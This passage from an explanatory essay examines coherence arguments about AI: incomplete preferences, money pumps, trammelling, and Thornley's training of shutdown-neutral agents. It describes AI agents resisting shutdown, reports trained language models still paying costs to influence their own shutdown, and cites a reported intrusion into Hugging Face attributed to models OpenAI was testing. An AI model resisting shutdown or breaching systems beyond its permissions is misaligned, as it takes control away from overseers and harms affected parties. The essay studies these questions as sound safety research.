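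Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, persuaded him that this was wrong, in an exchange that became *A Stylized Dialogue on John Wentworth's Claims About Markets*. The members of a committee can make deals, and once they do, the committee's preferences become complete. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, set out the argument with a pizza that the two of them, John and David, have to share. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

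| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

Suppose John and David are equally likely to have mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. If they keep their vetoes, they end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. John's expected utility is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and David's is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If they both agree to give up their vetoes before any offer arrives, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which raises John's expected utility to 2 and David's to 2.5. The pair then acts on a complete ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last.

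The deal has to be fair to both John and David. If the chance of the anchovy-to-pepperoni offer were 75%, David's expected utility would fall from 2.5 to 2.25, and he would refuse to sign. They can fix this by randomising. If David's promise binds him with probability one third, the two swaps become equally likely, and the chance of ending up with anchovy is the same as before the deal. The only change is that a 25% chance of mushroom becomes a 25% chance of pepperoni. David's expected utility rises from 2.5 to 2.75, and John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

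Wentworth and Lorell argue that a deal like this is available whenever a system prefers one option to another and has no preference between some third option and either of them. If no such trio exists, a utility function already fits the system's preferences. They conclude that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them, by contract, by commitment or by modifying itself.

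### Does the deal add anything?

Wentworth and Lorell offer the argument as a sketch and point out an oddity in it. The committee members care about the future when they sign the contract, but consider only the current offer when they trade. Thornley's reply focuses on this inconsistency. An agent that plans ahead can compare whole courses of action and reject any that both members consider worse than another. In the example, giving up both vetoes is better for both members than keeping them, so the agent would choose those trades without a contract. An agent that doesn't plan ahead never learns that it missed the pepperoni, so it has no reason to change.

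In the remaining case, a far-sighted designer, or a training process, shapes a short-sighted agent. Wentworth and Lorell suggest this case, and Thornley accepts that the gaps in the agent's preferences might then disappear. But he points out that this differs from the traditional claim, in which the agent itself notices its losses, and that a far-sighted designer might also decide to leave the gaps in.

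Designers don't always gain by filling a gap in an agent's preferences. Suppose an agent will face one of two situations, each with probability one half. In the first, taking the album rather than the egg leads to an offer of the egg plus a dollar. In the second, taking the egg leads to an offer of the album plus a dollar. A short-sighted agent that takes the egg with probability $p$ misses the better outcome with probability $0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5$. This probability stays the same if the designer makes the agent always take the egg or always take the album.

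Wentworth replies that real agents seldom know which trades are coming, and that small decision trees leave out this uncertainty. Suppose an agent that swaps the egg for the album has only a 50% chance of later being offered the egg plus a dollar in exchange for the album. If it accepts both swaps when offered, it will end up with either the album or the egg plus a dollar. It can't get anything it likes less than the egg, and it might get something it likes more. Has an agent that keeps the egg lost out?

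To say that it has, we need a principle such as preferring one gamble to another if its outcome is never worse and is sometimes better. Francis and Gustafsson show that this principle produces cycles when an agent has gaps in its preferences. One example involves three gambles whose outcomes depend on which of three equally likely events occurs.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
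| First gamble | Egg + $1 | Album | Egg |
| Second gamble | Egg | Egg + $1 | Album |
| Third gamble | Album | Egg | Egg + $1 |

The first gamble beats the second if event 1 occurs, and the agent has no preference between their outcomes otherwise. So the principle requires it to prefer the first gamble to the second. In the same way, it must prefer the second to the third, and the third to the first. An agent that adopted the principle to avoid losing out would therefore acquire cyclic preferences, which are the easiest kind to exploit. I think this is a good reason to deny that keeping the egg is a loss.

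An agent with gaps in its preferences still can't treat gambles however it likes. Suppose one gamble on a fair coin gives the egg on heads and the album on tails, and another gives the album plus a dollar on heads and the egg plus a dollar on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the two outcomes. Francis and Gustafsson argue that it should prefer the second gamble anyway, because that gamble offers the same chance of each prize, plus a dollar. An agent can follow their advice and still have no preference between the egg and the album.

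### Does the agent turn into a maximiser as it goes along?

As a side effect of Thornley's policy, an agent that has turned down the egg will from then on choose the album over the egg minus a dollar, as if it preferred the album. Every choice across a gap adds another such constraint. Critics such as Wentworth worry that after enough choices, the agent will have gradually completed its preferences and become indistinguishable from a maximiser. Petersen calls this trammelling.

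Thornley describes behaviour that the policy allows but no maximiser could show. The agent swaps the egg for the album, swaps back, and then declines to swap the egg for the album plus a dollar. A maximiser willing to trade in both directions would have to be indifferent between the two, so it would accept the last trade to get the extra dollar.

Petersen's main answer, developed with Eric Chen, is that following through on an arbitrary choice is not the same as having a preference. Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away. Once it starts walking, we can predict where it will end up. But it could just as well have set off the other way, and might do so if we put it back at the start. On this view, an agent that knows the structure of its decision problem doesn't complete its preferences by choosing, because every plan that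 was acceptable at the outset was equally open to it.

This conceptual argument does not cover an agent that discovers options it had never thought of. Petersen proves bounds on trammelling for such agents, assuming that chance plays no part. If the decision tree grows but no new outcomes appear, no trammelling occurs. If new outcomes do appear, trammelling can occur, but it is never complete. If we sort the outcomes into classes so that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but no two from different classes, its choice will stay arbitrary between at least as many outcomes as there are classes, however many choices it faces.

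The bound requires comparability to be transitive, and ordinary preference gaps don't satisfy this. The owner of the wedding album can compare the egg with the egg plus a million dollars, and presumably the latter with the album, but she can't compare the egg with the album. So the outcomes don't sort into classes of comparable outcomes, and the theorem doesn't apply to her. It applies to agents whose incomparable outcomes stay incomparable however much one of them is improved.

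Wentworth was not satisfied with the conceptual argument either. He objected that if the goal is to build a machine that lets people turn it off, its actual behaviour matters, not whether it could have acted differently. A machine might choose at random between a plan in which somebody presses its off switch and one in which nobody does, then defend whichever it chose. Petersen agreed that gaps in the machine's preferences would not prevent this on their own.

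### Gaps as a safety measure

Thornley wants to use preference gaps to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down. Several theorems suggest that agents will often have an incentive to cause or prevent their own shutdown, but *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) notes that all of them assume complete preferences. A maximiser is neutral about shutdown only if running for a short time and running for a long time have exactly the same expected utility, so any small improvement to the longer run gives it a reason to prevent shutdown. An agent with a preference gap between the two can stay neutral after the improvement.

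The proposal is therefore to train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, measured as time until shutdown. The agent might prefer making five paperclips to making four before a shutdown on Tuesday, but it would have no preference between any trajectory that ends on Tuesday and any that ends on Wednesday. If the agent can compare all trajectories of the same length, its preference gaps are the wide kind that Petersen's bound covers.

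Wouldn't such an agent resist shutdown at random? Thornley's answer is that a competent agent in the real world is never certain when it will be shut down. Every action leaves some chance of every length, so its choices are between lotteries. He proves that, with some further conditions, the agent will then prefer lottery X to lottery Y when

$$\sum_{l} u(X \mid l) > \sum_{l} u(Y \mid l),$$

where $u(X \mid l)$ is the expected utility of X given that the trajectory has length $l$. The probabilities of the different lengths do not appear. The agent behaves like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down.

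Thornley illustrates this with an agent that cares only about paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90% chance of stopping early with one paperclip and a 10% chance of stopping late with three. If it resists, it ends up with one fewer paperclip in each case but reverses the odds, giving a 10% chance of stopping early with none and a 90% chance of stopping late with two. A maximiser compares 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 paperclips with 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and resists. The agent with gaps leaves out the probabilities, compares 1 + 3 = 4 with 0 + 2 = 2, and allows shutdown. This result depends on resistance leaving the agent with fewer paperclips whether it stops early or late. Thornley thinks it nearly always will, since resisting takes time and energy that the agent could have used to make paperclips.

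To train such agents, Thornley and his collaborators put them through a series of identical-looking rounds and reduce the reward for repeating a trajectory length. In round $i$, an agent that collects a coin of value $c$ receives

$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\left(\frac{c}{m}\right),$$

where $a$ is the number of times it has already chosen that length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, $m$ is the most it could have collected in a trajectory of that length, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two lengths, $\lambda$ is 0.9, and the agent chose the short one in each of the first four rounds. In the fifth, the short one pays 0.81 times the basic reward and the long one about 1.23 times. Since the agent can't remember what it chose before, its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

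Thornley and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, found that this worked for simple agents moving around a grid. Cullen and colleagues extended it to deep reinforcement learning agents and a language model, and tested them on problems they had not seen in training. For randomness in choosing trajectory length, the two kinds of grid agent scored 0.75 and 0.77 out of a maximum of 1, and the language model scored 0.96. In one of the language model's problems, the short trajectory offers a coin worth 2 and the long one offers a coin worth 4. An agent that wanted coins and was indifferent about length would always take the 4, so choosing each half the time is good evidence of a gap in its preferences.

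A harder test is whether the agent will give something up to influence its own shutdown. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests this with language models in situations unlike those in training. Training roughly halved the average probability that a model would do so. Qwen's dropped to 0.30, from 0.62 before training, and Llama's dropped to 0.23, from 0.42. These are large reductions, but the theory predicts that a neutral agent would never do so, so these models have the intended preferences only in part.

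It is also unclear whether a capable agent would keep the gaps in its preferences. Thornley argues that money pumps give it no reason to fill them, because it can avoid loss by sticking to its plans. But he has conceded that it may have no reason to preserve them either. An agent that prefers A to B will usually resist a change that would make it prefer B, since it would then make choices that look bad to it now. An agent with a gap between A and B doesn't mind choosing A, so it may not resist acquiring a preference for A.

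*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes dropping the continuity axiom as well as completeness, so that a robot can value obeying a shutdown instruction infinitely more than doing its task.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects to what agents give up under Thornley's approach. He considers a game that lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button and has time to collect both coins. An agent trained to be neutral presses it only half the time, and would do so however many coins the extra steps made available. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he shouldn't pay his taxes because he will be richer if he doesn't, whether or not he goes to jail.

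Cullen and colleagues anticipate this point and measure usefulness relative to the length the agent has chosen, because rewarding total coins would teach it to prefer longer trajectories. On that measure, their grid agents did 11% and 18% better than agents with an ordinary reward, but the measure leaves out the loss that Thorstad describes. That loss falls on the people who wanted the coins. The agent loses nothing by its own preferences, since it never preferred the longer game.

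## Does calling an agent an expected utility maximiser predict anything about what it does?

If a capable agent fills every gap in its preferences and satisfies all the axioms, we can describe it as an expected utility maximiser. The last step of the coherence argument is that this description helps us predict what the agent will do. It can only help if it rules out some behaviour, and in 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that it rules out none.

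### A utility function for every policy

Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) constructs a utility function for any policy that gives an action for every possible history. After each history, the action the policy takes has a utility of 1 and every other action has a utility of 0. The policy maximises utility because it gets 1 at every step and no action can get more.

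Two of Shah's examples of expected utility maximisers are a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A. Neither is goal-directed, in the sense of consistently acting to make some outcomes more likely than others. It is also hard to see how anyone could exploit the twitching robot, since it doesn't seem to want anything.

The construction needs a correction if the agent can affect how long it runs, as an author of an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out in a comment. Suppose an agent can run for up to ten steps, and its policy is to press its off switch at the first step or, failing that, to sit still. Following the policy earns 1. Leaving the switch alone earns 0 at the first step, but the agent can then sit still for nine steps and earn 9. So a maximiser would depart from the policy it was supposed to represent.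 The solution is to stop paying the agent as soon as it departs. If $\pi(h_s)$ is the action the policy gives after history $h_s$, and $a_s$ is the action the agent takes, the utility at step $t$ is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_s = \pi(h_s) \text{ for every } s \leq t, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Leaving the switch alone now earns nothing at any step, so pressing it is best. Shah replied that he had assumed the agent runs forever, in which case both versions work.

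Circular trades can also be consistent with maximising expected utility. In an example from Bales, an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. This looks like the passenger with the three taxi rides. But the agent might prefer a banana to an apple at the first trade, a carrot to a banana at the second, and an apple to a carrot at the third. Philosophers call such detailed distinctions between options fine individuation, and were discussing the problem by the early 1990s. One proposed solution is to ask people whether they were distinguishing the options so finely, and to call them inconsistent if they were not, but this means no longer detecting inconsistency from behaviour alone.

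None of this contradicts the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. In a later comment, Shah described the theorem as a way of compressing a list of choices. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, so recording an arbitrary choice from each pair takes 45 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes is enough. There are infinitely many lotteries over the ten outcomes, but if the agent's choices between lotteries satisfy the axioms, ten numbers are enough to describe all those choices. The theorem doesn't restrict what the ten numbers are.

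Shah added that a sound argument for AI risk should also work in a universe without chance, where the AI could predict everything perfectly. Most of the axioms would have nothing to apply to there, and the theorem would imply only that the AI's preferences are transitive. It would be very strange if we could infer from this alone that the AI would take over the world.

Knowing only that an agent maximises expected utility tells us little about what it will do. Suppose an agent chooses between left and right ten times, so it has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible trajectories, and we know only that it maximises some utility function over them. If we draw the utility of each trajectory independently at random, every trajectory is equally likely to be the best. Even after watching nine choices, we can predict the tenth no better than by tossing a coin.

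Shah argues that even an intelligent agent could behave like the twitching robot, because a machine could in principle contain an excellent model of the world that has no effect on its actions. He agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but points out that this is a fact about the people who build AI and doesn't follow from any theorem about preferences.

The twitching robot is different from a robot that tries to twitch as much as possible. The latter would have a reason to protect itself from breakdowns, and perhaps to acquire resources. The twitching robot, which is just a random number generator connected to some motors, would do neither. If it broke down, we could still call it a utility maximiser by saying that its utility function gave a 1 to breaking down at that moment.

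Warnings about slightly wrong utility functions depend on the same distinction. Shah imagines a function that assigns 1 to good histories and 0 to bad ones, but mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which he stubs his toe. A machine that maximised this slightly wrong function would not cause a catastrophe. The warnings make sense for a machine that pursues a goal and is mistaken about something important, such as what people value. Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" assumes that an AI has goals, so it can't be used to show that an AI will have them.

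### States or trajectories?

Shah's construction works because it attaches utilities to whole histories. Attaching them to states of the world instead might avoid it. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, considered both options in February 2019 and found serious problems with each.

Ngo pointed out that the axioms concern hypothetical choices at a single moment, between lotteries with known probabilities. The coherence argument is about an agent's observable behaviour over time, with imperfect information. To connect the two, we have to decide what the agent's preferences are about.

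If preferences are about momentary states, the taxi passenger is incoherent, as Arbital intended. But then many ordinary aims can't be expressed. Ngo gives the example of an author who wants to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. No snapshot of the world could show whether she had succeeded, because records of earlier readings might have been lost or forged. Shah suggested to him another example, a musician who wants to play a great song from beginning to end. She wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing she had played the rest.

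Ngo thinks most people have some preferences of this kind, because they care about duties and virtues as well as results. Some proposed AI designs have them too. Eric Drexler has suggested building AI systems as services that must finish within a fixed time and budget, and a single snapshot does not show whether a service has kept to those limits.

Preferences over states have a further problem, which is that an agent indifferent between all states can do anything without violating an axiom. Ruling out so much indifference as unrealistic would make coherence depend partly on our judgement of what is realistic. A commenter replied that exact ties almost never occur if we draw utilities at random from a continuous range, but agreed that ruling them out was still subjective.

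If preferences are instead about trajectories, we can describe what the author and the musician want, but we can also explain any other behaviour. The world only plays out once, so whatever an agent does, we can say that it preferred the trajectory that occurred. The taxi passenger might enjoy round trips. Ngo considered this a decisive objection to any claim that advanced agents will *appear* coherent in this sense. He also knew of no theorem that requires preferences to be about states, and no compelling argument that the preferences of advanced AI systems will be about states.

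This objection is weaker for software, because researchers can run a program more than once. Wentworth made this point to Shah, arguing that we can often specify what a system would do in other circumstances. For example, a researcher could reset a program to the same starting point three times, offer it a different pair of cities each time, and find that its choices form a circle. She would still have to assume that Berkeley is the same outcome whichever city the program could have had instead. Shah agreed that expected utility has some content when we have this kind of evidence. He was objecting to an argument that starts only from the AI's intelligence, before there is any system to test.

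Utility can also be defined in ways that fall between scoring a single moment and scoring a whole trajectory. One commenter suggested, roughly, that utility should build up over time at a rate that depends only on the current state. The taxi passenger would then be incoherent again, because San Francisco could not be better than Berkeley in the morning and worse in the afternoon. But this still doesn't capture the aim of the author, who wants people to read her book in every one of the thousand years. A book read in 999 of them would fail that aim, yet it would be worth 99.9% as much as one read in all of them.

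Another commenter argued that coherence arguments work for preferences about any period of the future, and start to fail only when an agent cares more about its immediate actions than about their consequences. This distinction seems right, because it explains why the author's aim can help us predict what she will do, while the twitching robot's "aim" can't. But we can't tell from the axioms which of these an agent will care about more.

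### Which differences count?

In a comment on Ngo's post, Wei Dai proposed still defining utility over trajectories but ignoring most of the differences between them. He puts two trajectories in the same group if no optimisation process, such as evolution or a company training an AI, is likely to distinguish between them. A utility function must assign the same utility to every trajectory in a group. Presumably no such process distinguishes one random sequence of robot twitches from another. So no utility function can single out the exact sequence the robot produced, and Shah's construction no longer works.

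Even under Dai's proposal, the passenger's round trip could maximise expected utility. Plenty of people care about $150, so the trip and an evening at home belong to different groups. But a utility function could still rank the group in which she is poorer above the other, or rank every group equally. To call the trip a mistake, we have to know that she would rather have the money.

The proposal assumed that whatever process shaped an agent would correct behaviour that did badly by the process's own standards. It is therefore a claim about highly optimised agents rather than intelligent ones, and Dai pointed out that Yudkowsky had drawn the same distinction. Yudkowsky allowed that someone might build a powerful agent by applying enormous computing power to known algorithms, and then prevent it from improving itself. He thought it 75% likely that strong, general optimisation would have shaped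 any agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival.

Ngo answered that if the argument depends on facts about which goals to expect, coherence adds little to it. Dai was unsure what larger conclusion the argument was meant to support, but thought the prediction might be interesting in its own right.

Wentworth's solution is to choose a resource and ask whether the agent wastes it. The case of Robert, the hospital administrator, shows why this helps. We could call some of his spending wasteful because we had already decided to count only lives and dollars. If we had treated every patient on every day as a separate kind of outcome, we could have justified any purchase.

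Wentworth therefore called the claim that all behaviour maximises some utility function "wildly misleading". We can always invent objectives that a system achieves efficiently, but this doesn't mean that the system uses energy or money efficiently. His example is the bacterium *E. coli* swimming in search of food. It has limited energy, so a theorem about using energy efficiently should help us predict how it swims. Those predictions might be false, but we would then learn something about the bacterium or the pressures that shaped it.

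Shah agreed with most of this. When someone studies a particular system, it is often obvious which resource is limited, and they can then use the theorems to predict something about the system's behaviour. But we must also assume that the agent has no preferences about how it uses the resource, and that it wants something the resource can help it get. Evolution gives us good reason to assume both about a bacterium, but we know much less about the preferences of a machine that nobody has built yet.

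Wentworth also considered an agent that acquires enormous amounts of every resource and then uses them inefficiently. He hopes to cover such cases by defining a powerful agent as one that can steer distant parts of the world into a small number of states. He has argued that such steering is equivalent to maximising expected utility, but the theorem that would connect it to coherence is still a guess.

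### Would simplicity help?

We could also limit how complicated a utility function may be. Shah's construction seems vulnerable to such a limit, since it may need a separate entry for every history. After 300 steps, an agent that receives one of two observations at each step could have seen any of $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, sequences. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no machine could store an arbitrary action for each sequence. The commenter who corrected the construction argued on these grounds that any AI we build will be far from arbitrary.

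Shah replied that we could still build the randomly twitching robot. The agent that always chooses an action starting with A is even simpler, since its policy fits in one line, and a utility function that rewards it for following that policy takes only a few more words. In general, Shah's utility function is barely longer than the policy it comes from, so any policy simple enough to build has a utility function that is nearly as simple.

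Comparing the length of the utility function with the length of the policy would be more informative. A list of a strong chess program's moves in every position would be enormous, but the short description "it tries to win" tells us a lot about them. For the agent that likes the letter A, the utility function is no shorter than a direct description of what it does. Laurent Orseau's work on "agents and devices" can be read as an attempt to formalise the difference between real agents and things that merely fit some utility function.

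The AI safety researcher Alex Turner asks instead which policies are best under *most* reward functions. He draws the reward for each state independently at random and considers agents that care more and more about the distant future. He proves that, in the limit, the best policies tend to be those that keep more final states within reach, and he explains resource acquisition as a special case. Twitching is still the best policy under some reward functions, but they are rare. His proof covers only the limit, and developers don't choose rewards at random. The result also predicts nothing about the agent that turns left or right, because both turns leave the same number of trajectories open.

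Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, so finding a utility function that fits its behaviour doesn't make it coherent. If the taxi passenger wants to be at home with her money, her trip is a mistake, even if an observer can invent preferences that would justify it.

This is a reasonable account of why the trip is a mistake, but it is hard to apply to a machine. A critic objected that Grace explains what the internal preferences are only by referring to the behaviour they tend to produce. Anyone who calls an agent a maximiser only because it acts like one also can't use her solution.

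### Training that grades outcomes

Yudkowsky answered Shah's post in a comment in the second half of 2026, nearly eight years after it appeared. He thought it completely missed how the argument works. He argued that almost any reinforcement learning environment that grades later outcomes will give low grades to strategies that go in circles. Evolution does the same to organisms, which is why animals mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. An agent could have an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades, but training would eliminate it.

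Suppose a training environment gives 100 points for reaching a destination and deducts one point for every step. An agent that takes the direct route in ten steps scores 90. If it first makes a three-step loop, it scores 87. Training will therefore favour the direct route, even if we can write down a utility function that ranks the loop higher.

Yudkowsky also cited a real case, an intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI attributed the intrusion in July 2026 to models it was testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Yudkowsky argued that AI systems with arbitrary preferences about each local decision would have been too incoherent to carry it out. The case is good evidence that some trained systems can pursue an outcome through a long series of actions, but it is not evidence that every intelligent system must do so, which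 is the claim Shah was attacking.

Another commenter replied that the argument has two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, which still needs a justification. The second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will behave in ways people worry about, such as acquiring resources. An agent that wanted to ignore all long-term planning and act at random could do so with perfect competence, and would do none of these things. The commenter took Shah's point to be only that we can't leave out the first part.

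Yudkowsky's remarks about training could supply the missing reason, and the commenter considers them entirely valid. Developers already train AI systems to achieve outcomes, especially in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the final result is correct. The commenter strongly expects future AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But he thinks there is no airtight proof that they must, and that this leaves an important opportunity for people trying to make AI safe.

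Someone else objected that "coherence arguments" names a broad family of arguments, which includes Yudkowsky's point about training. The reply was that a forecast of what developers will do is a different kind of claim from a result about how effective agents behave. This distinction matters more than the name because a theorem about preferences would apply to every AI system, whereas the argument from training applies only to systems that someone trains in this way. The training argument is also limited to what the grader checks. If the grader checks only the answer, an agent's preferences about how to reach it won't lower its grade unless they change the answer.

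Shah's own forecast had already moved in the same direction. A year after the post, he wrote that he thought people were likely to build goal-directed agents, but that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem did not support this. In another comment, he said he had come to think deep reinforcement learning was more likely to produce general AI than he had once believed, so he expected more goal-directedness.

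### A classroom stock market

The commenter who divided the argument into two parts illustrated the missing premise with a pretend stock market in a high school. The students don't care how much fake money they have at the end of the period, but they care a lot about making share prices match their favourite funny numbers, such as 69 and 666. Nobody would take the large, obvious opportunities for profit. The usual theorems about efficient markets would fail here because they assume that traders want money.

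Another commenter answered that students who chase funny prices would soon run out of money, and that anyone who happened to follow a more coherent procedure would end up making most of the trades. If a student pays 69 for a share that will pay out 50 at the end of the period, whoever sells it to her gains 19. No one has to value coherence for this to happen, as long as the students differ in how they trade.

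This is a good reply if some students do trade for profit and those who lose their money can't get more. If every student is equally indifferent to profit, the odd prices could easily last for a single class period. The reply also concerns the market rather than the students. A student who has lost all her fake money may still care only about the number 69, and may have done well by her own standards. The market rewards people for making money whether or not they want to make it. The commenter who invented the classroom example made a similar point about AI, where the dispute is over whether the system will care almost exclusively about outcomes.

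### What has to be added

Bales agrees with Shah that we can't predict anything about what an AI system will do from the bare model. He adds that fixing the utilities is not enough, since we could still choose the probabilities to fit its behaviour. Suppose we know the taxi passenger cares only about money. Her third $50 ride still makes sense if she believes it comes with a 10% chance of a $1,000 prize, which is worth $100 on average.

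The model therefore becomes informative only when we restrict both the utilities and the probabilities we may attribute to the agent. Bales suggests restricting the probabilities by arguing that advanced systems will be fairly well calibrated, so the passenger could not believe in the prize without evidence. Restricting the utilities is harder. If future systems descend from today's techniques, studying current systems might tell us what to expect. There might also be general reasons to expect simple utility functions, such as their being easier to compute with. Either way, we need to know a lot about the AI system before we can use the model, whereas the coherence argument was appealing because it seemed to require very little such knowledge.

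Chess shows how much depends on these restrictions. Bales describes a utility function that gives 1 for every game of chess won, wherever and whenever it is played, with no limit on the number of games. An agent that maximised it might well try to survive and acquire resources, like Omohundro's chess robot. Yet, as a commenter on Shah's post observed, ordinary chess programs became far better than any human without trying to take over the computers they run on. They choose only between legal moves, and the outcomes they evaluate are board positions. Both the robot and the programs are expected utility maximisers, so we can't predict this difference in behaviour without knowing which outcomes each one evaluates.

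Bales would keep the expected utility model as one of several, alongside game theory and less formal ideas of goal-directedness, despite some sympathy with the view that it is unnecessary once we know this much about an agent's goals. With suitable restrictions, the model can rule out some behaviour. For example, an expected utility maximiser that cares only about how much money it ends up with will not make both of the popular choices in the Allais paradox. Without restrictions, the model fits a chess robot that resists being switched off and one that switches itself off equally well.

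## Why would training, evolution or competition remove incoherence?

The expected utility model's predictions apply to a real machine only if something has removed the machine's inconsistencies. The second premise of the coherence argument is that something will have done so by the time an agent is sufficiently capable. Yudkowsky makes the fullest case for this premise in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, the essay with the three taxi rides.

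### From wasted fares to apparent coherence

The Arbital essay starts from the idea that violating the axioms goes with wasteful behaviour, such as paying for a round trip by taxi. It then argues that strong and general optimisation will remove wasteful behaviour when a better alternative is easy to see. The passenger may notice that it has spent $150 for nothing, its programmers may object to the taxi bill, or a training process may reinforce whichever version of the agent stays at home. Each of these corrects a particular loss, even if nobody knows any decision theory or traces the loss to a circular preference.

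Yudkowsky expects an agent to look coherent to us once optimisation has removed all the waste that is easy to detect, but he doesn't expect it to be perfectly coherent. His example is a difficult theorem, A, and a lemma, B, that makes A much easier to prove. A system might put the probability of A at 30%. If it is then asked for the probability that A and B are both true, it might answer 60%, because considering B shows how A could be proved. A and B can't be more likely to both be true than A is alone, so an observer could detect the contradiction, even though the system never held both estimates at once.

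Yudkowsky therefore makes two weaker claims. The first is that advanced agents will obey some bounded theory of rationality, and that people will find no departures from it. He thinks this is plausible, but admits that nobody knows what the theory is. The second is that people won't be able to predict any specific, large violation. If a violation is simple enough for people to foresee, the agent can foresee it too, and if it is large enough for people to care about, the agent has good reason to fix it. Yudkowsky wants any practical conclusions to rest on this second claim.

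The second claim is much harder to refute, because someone would have to predict a specific contradiction before it occurs. Similarly, an amateur watching a chess grandmaster knows that grandmasters blunder, but she can't say which of the next ten moves will be the blunder. Whether the claim holds also depends on the observer, since someone with a strong chess program might predict the blunder when she can't.

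Yudkowsky's argument has one more step, which he calls implicit. If we can't predict any violations, we should reason about the agent as if it were coherent. He knows of no relevant case where this fails, but allows that there could be one. An amateur who assumed that a chess grandmaster never blundered would be slightly wrong, but probably less wrong than if she tried to guess the blunders.

He grants several exceptions. Some incoherence may do the agent no harm, so removing it isn't worth even a little computing power. An agent that swaps cities in a circle but never pays a fare might be an example. A process strong enough to produce an advanced agent might also be sure to miss one kind of incoherence. For that flaw to last, the agent would have to tolerate it in itself, since otherwise it would correct it later. There may also be a better way of making decisions than expected utility that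 people haven't existed long enough to discover.

Because of these exceptions, Yudkowsky advises against any safety plan that would fail catastrophically if advanced agents turned out to be incoherent. He also thinks someone who wanted an incoherent agent for safety reasons might be able to build one, but it would be difficult because training and the agent itself would both tend to undo the design.

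### How optimised is highly optimised?

The most disputed exception is a powerful agent that nothing has strongly optimised. A companion page from 2015, Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, gives two reasons to think such agents unlikely. Practical ways of producing a powerful agent tend to involve strong and general optimisation, and an agent that is already powerful would probably optimise itself. Since either process would be enough to make the agent highly optimised, the exception needs both an agent made by applying a lot of computing power to known algorithms and a way to stop it improving itself. The page describes the second requirement as harder to meet.

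Yudkowsky puts the probability of strong, general optimisation at 75%, so even if every other step of his argument is sound, there is a one in four chance that it doesn't apply to the agents it was meant for. Those agents might still be coherent for some other reason.

It isn't clear which claim the 75% applies to. One reader of the page asked whether "general" meant that the pressure acts on many of the agent's traits at once, or that it pushes the agent to become a general-purpose optimiser. The question came up again in the discussion of Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), where Shah wasn't sure what Yudkowsky meant by distinguishing intelligent agents from highly optimised ones. On a plain reading, one participant would have given the claim a probability above 95%, since nobody will find a powerful agent by accident. But on that reading the supposed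 exception is highly optimised too. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network, is a known algorithm and is very well optimised for that task.

I think Dijkstra's algorithm shows why claims about the coherence of capable agents need the word "general". A satnav that uses it will never send a driver from Berkeley to San Francisco to San Jose and back when she asked to stay in Berkeley. This doesn't tell us how the satnav would choose between Allais's gambles, because nobody optimised it for gambling. Optimisation removes the incoherence that lowers the score being optimised, so anyone forecasting an agent's behaviour has to specify that score.

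### A force of unknown strength

Grace argues for the weaker claim that incoherence creates an incentive for change. This incentive may act on the agent, on the people or processes that produce it, or through competition with more coherent agents. Her claim doesn't need a threshold for "sufficiently optimised". Shah had objected that a utility function can be found for any behaviour. Grace replies that coherence arguments can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out.

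One of her examples is an AI assistant that buys you a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts an upgrade to a $7 membership with morning classes, followed by a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. You now pay $6 a week for evening access, when you could have paid $5 for a membership without that restriction. If the assistant wants you to have a gym, a better gym and more money, but weights these differently at each offer, it is wasting money it would rather you kept. That gives it a reason to change how it chooses. It might have no such reason if it simply liked accepting offers.

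Grace guesses that an agent which reforms its incoherent preferences will end up close to where it started. If it has been willing to trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on about twelve rather than acquire an unrelated desire. An incoherent agent also wastes effort undoing its own work, like a company where each new chief executive reverses the last one's policies, so reform should get it more of what it wants. For these reasons she expects the force towards coherence to push agents towards goal-directed behaviour too, and only rarely to produce something like Shah's twitching robot.

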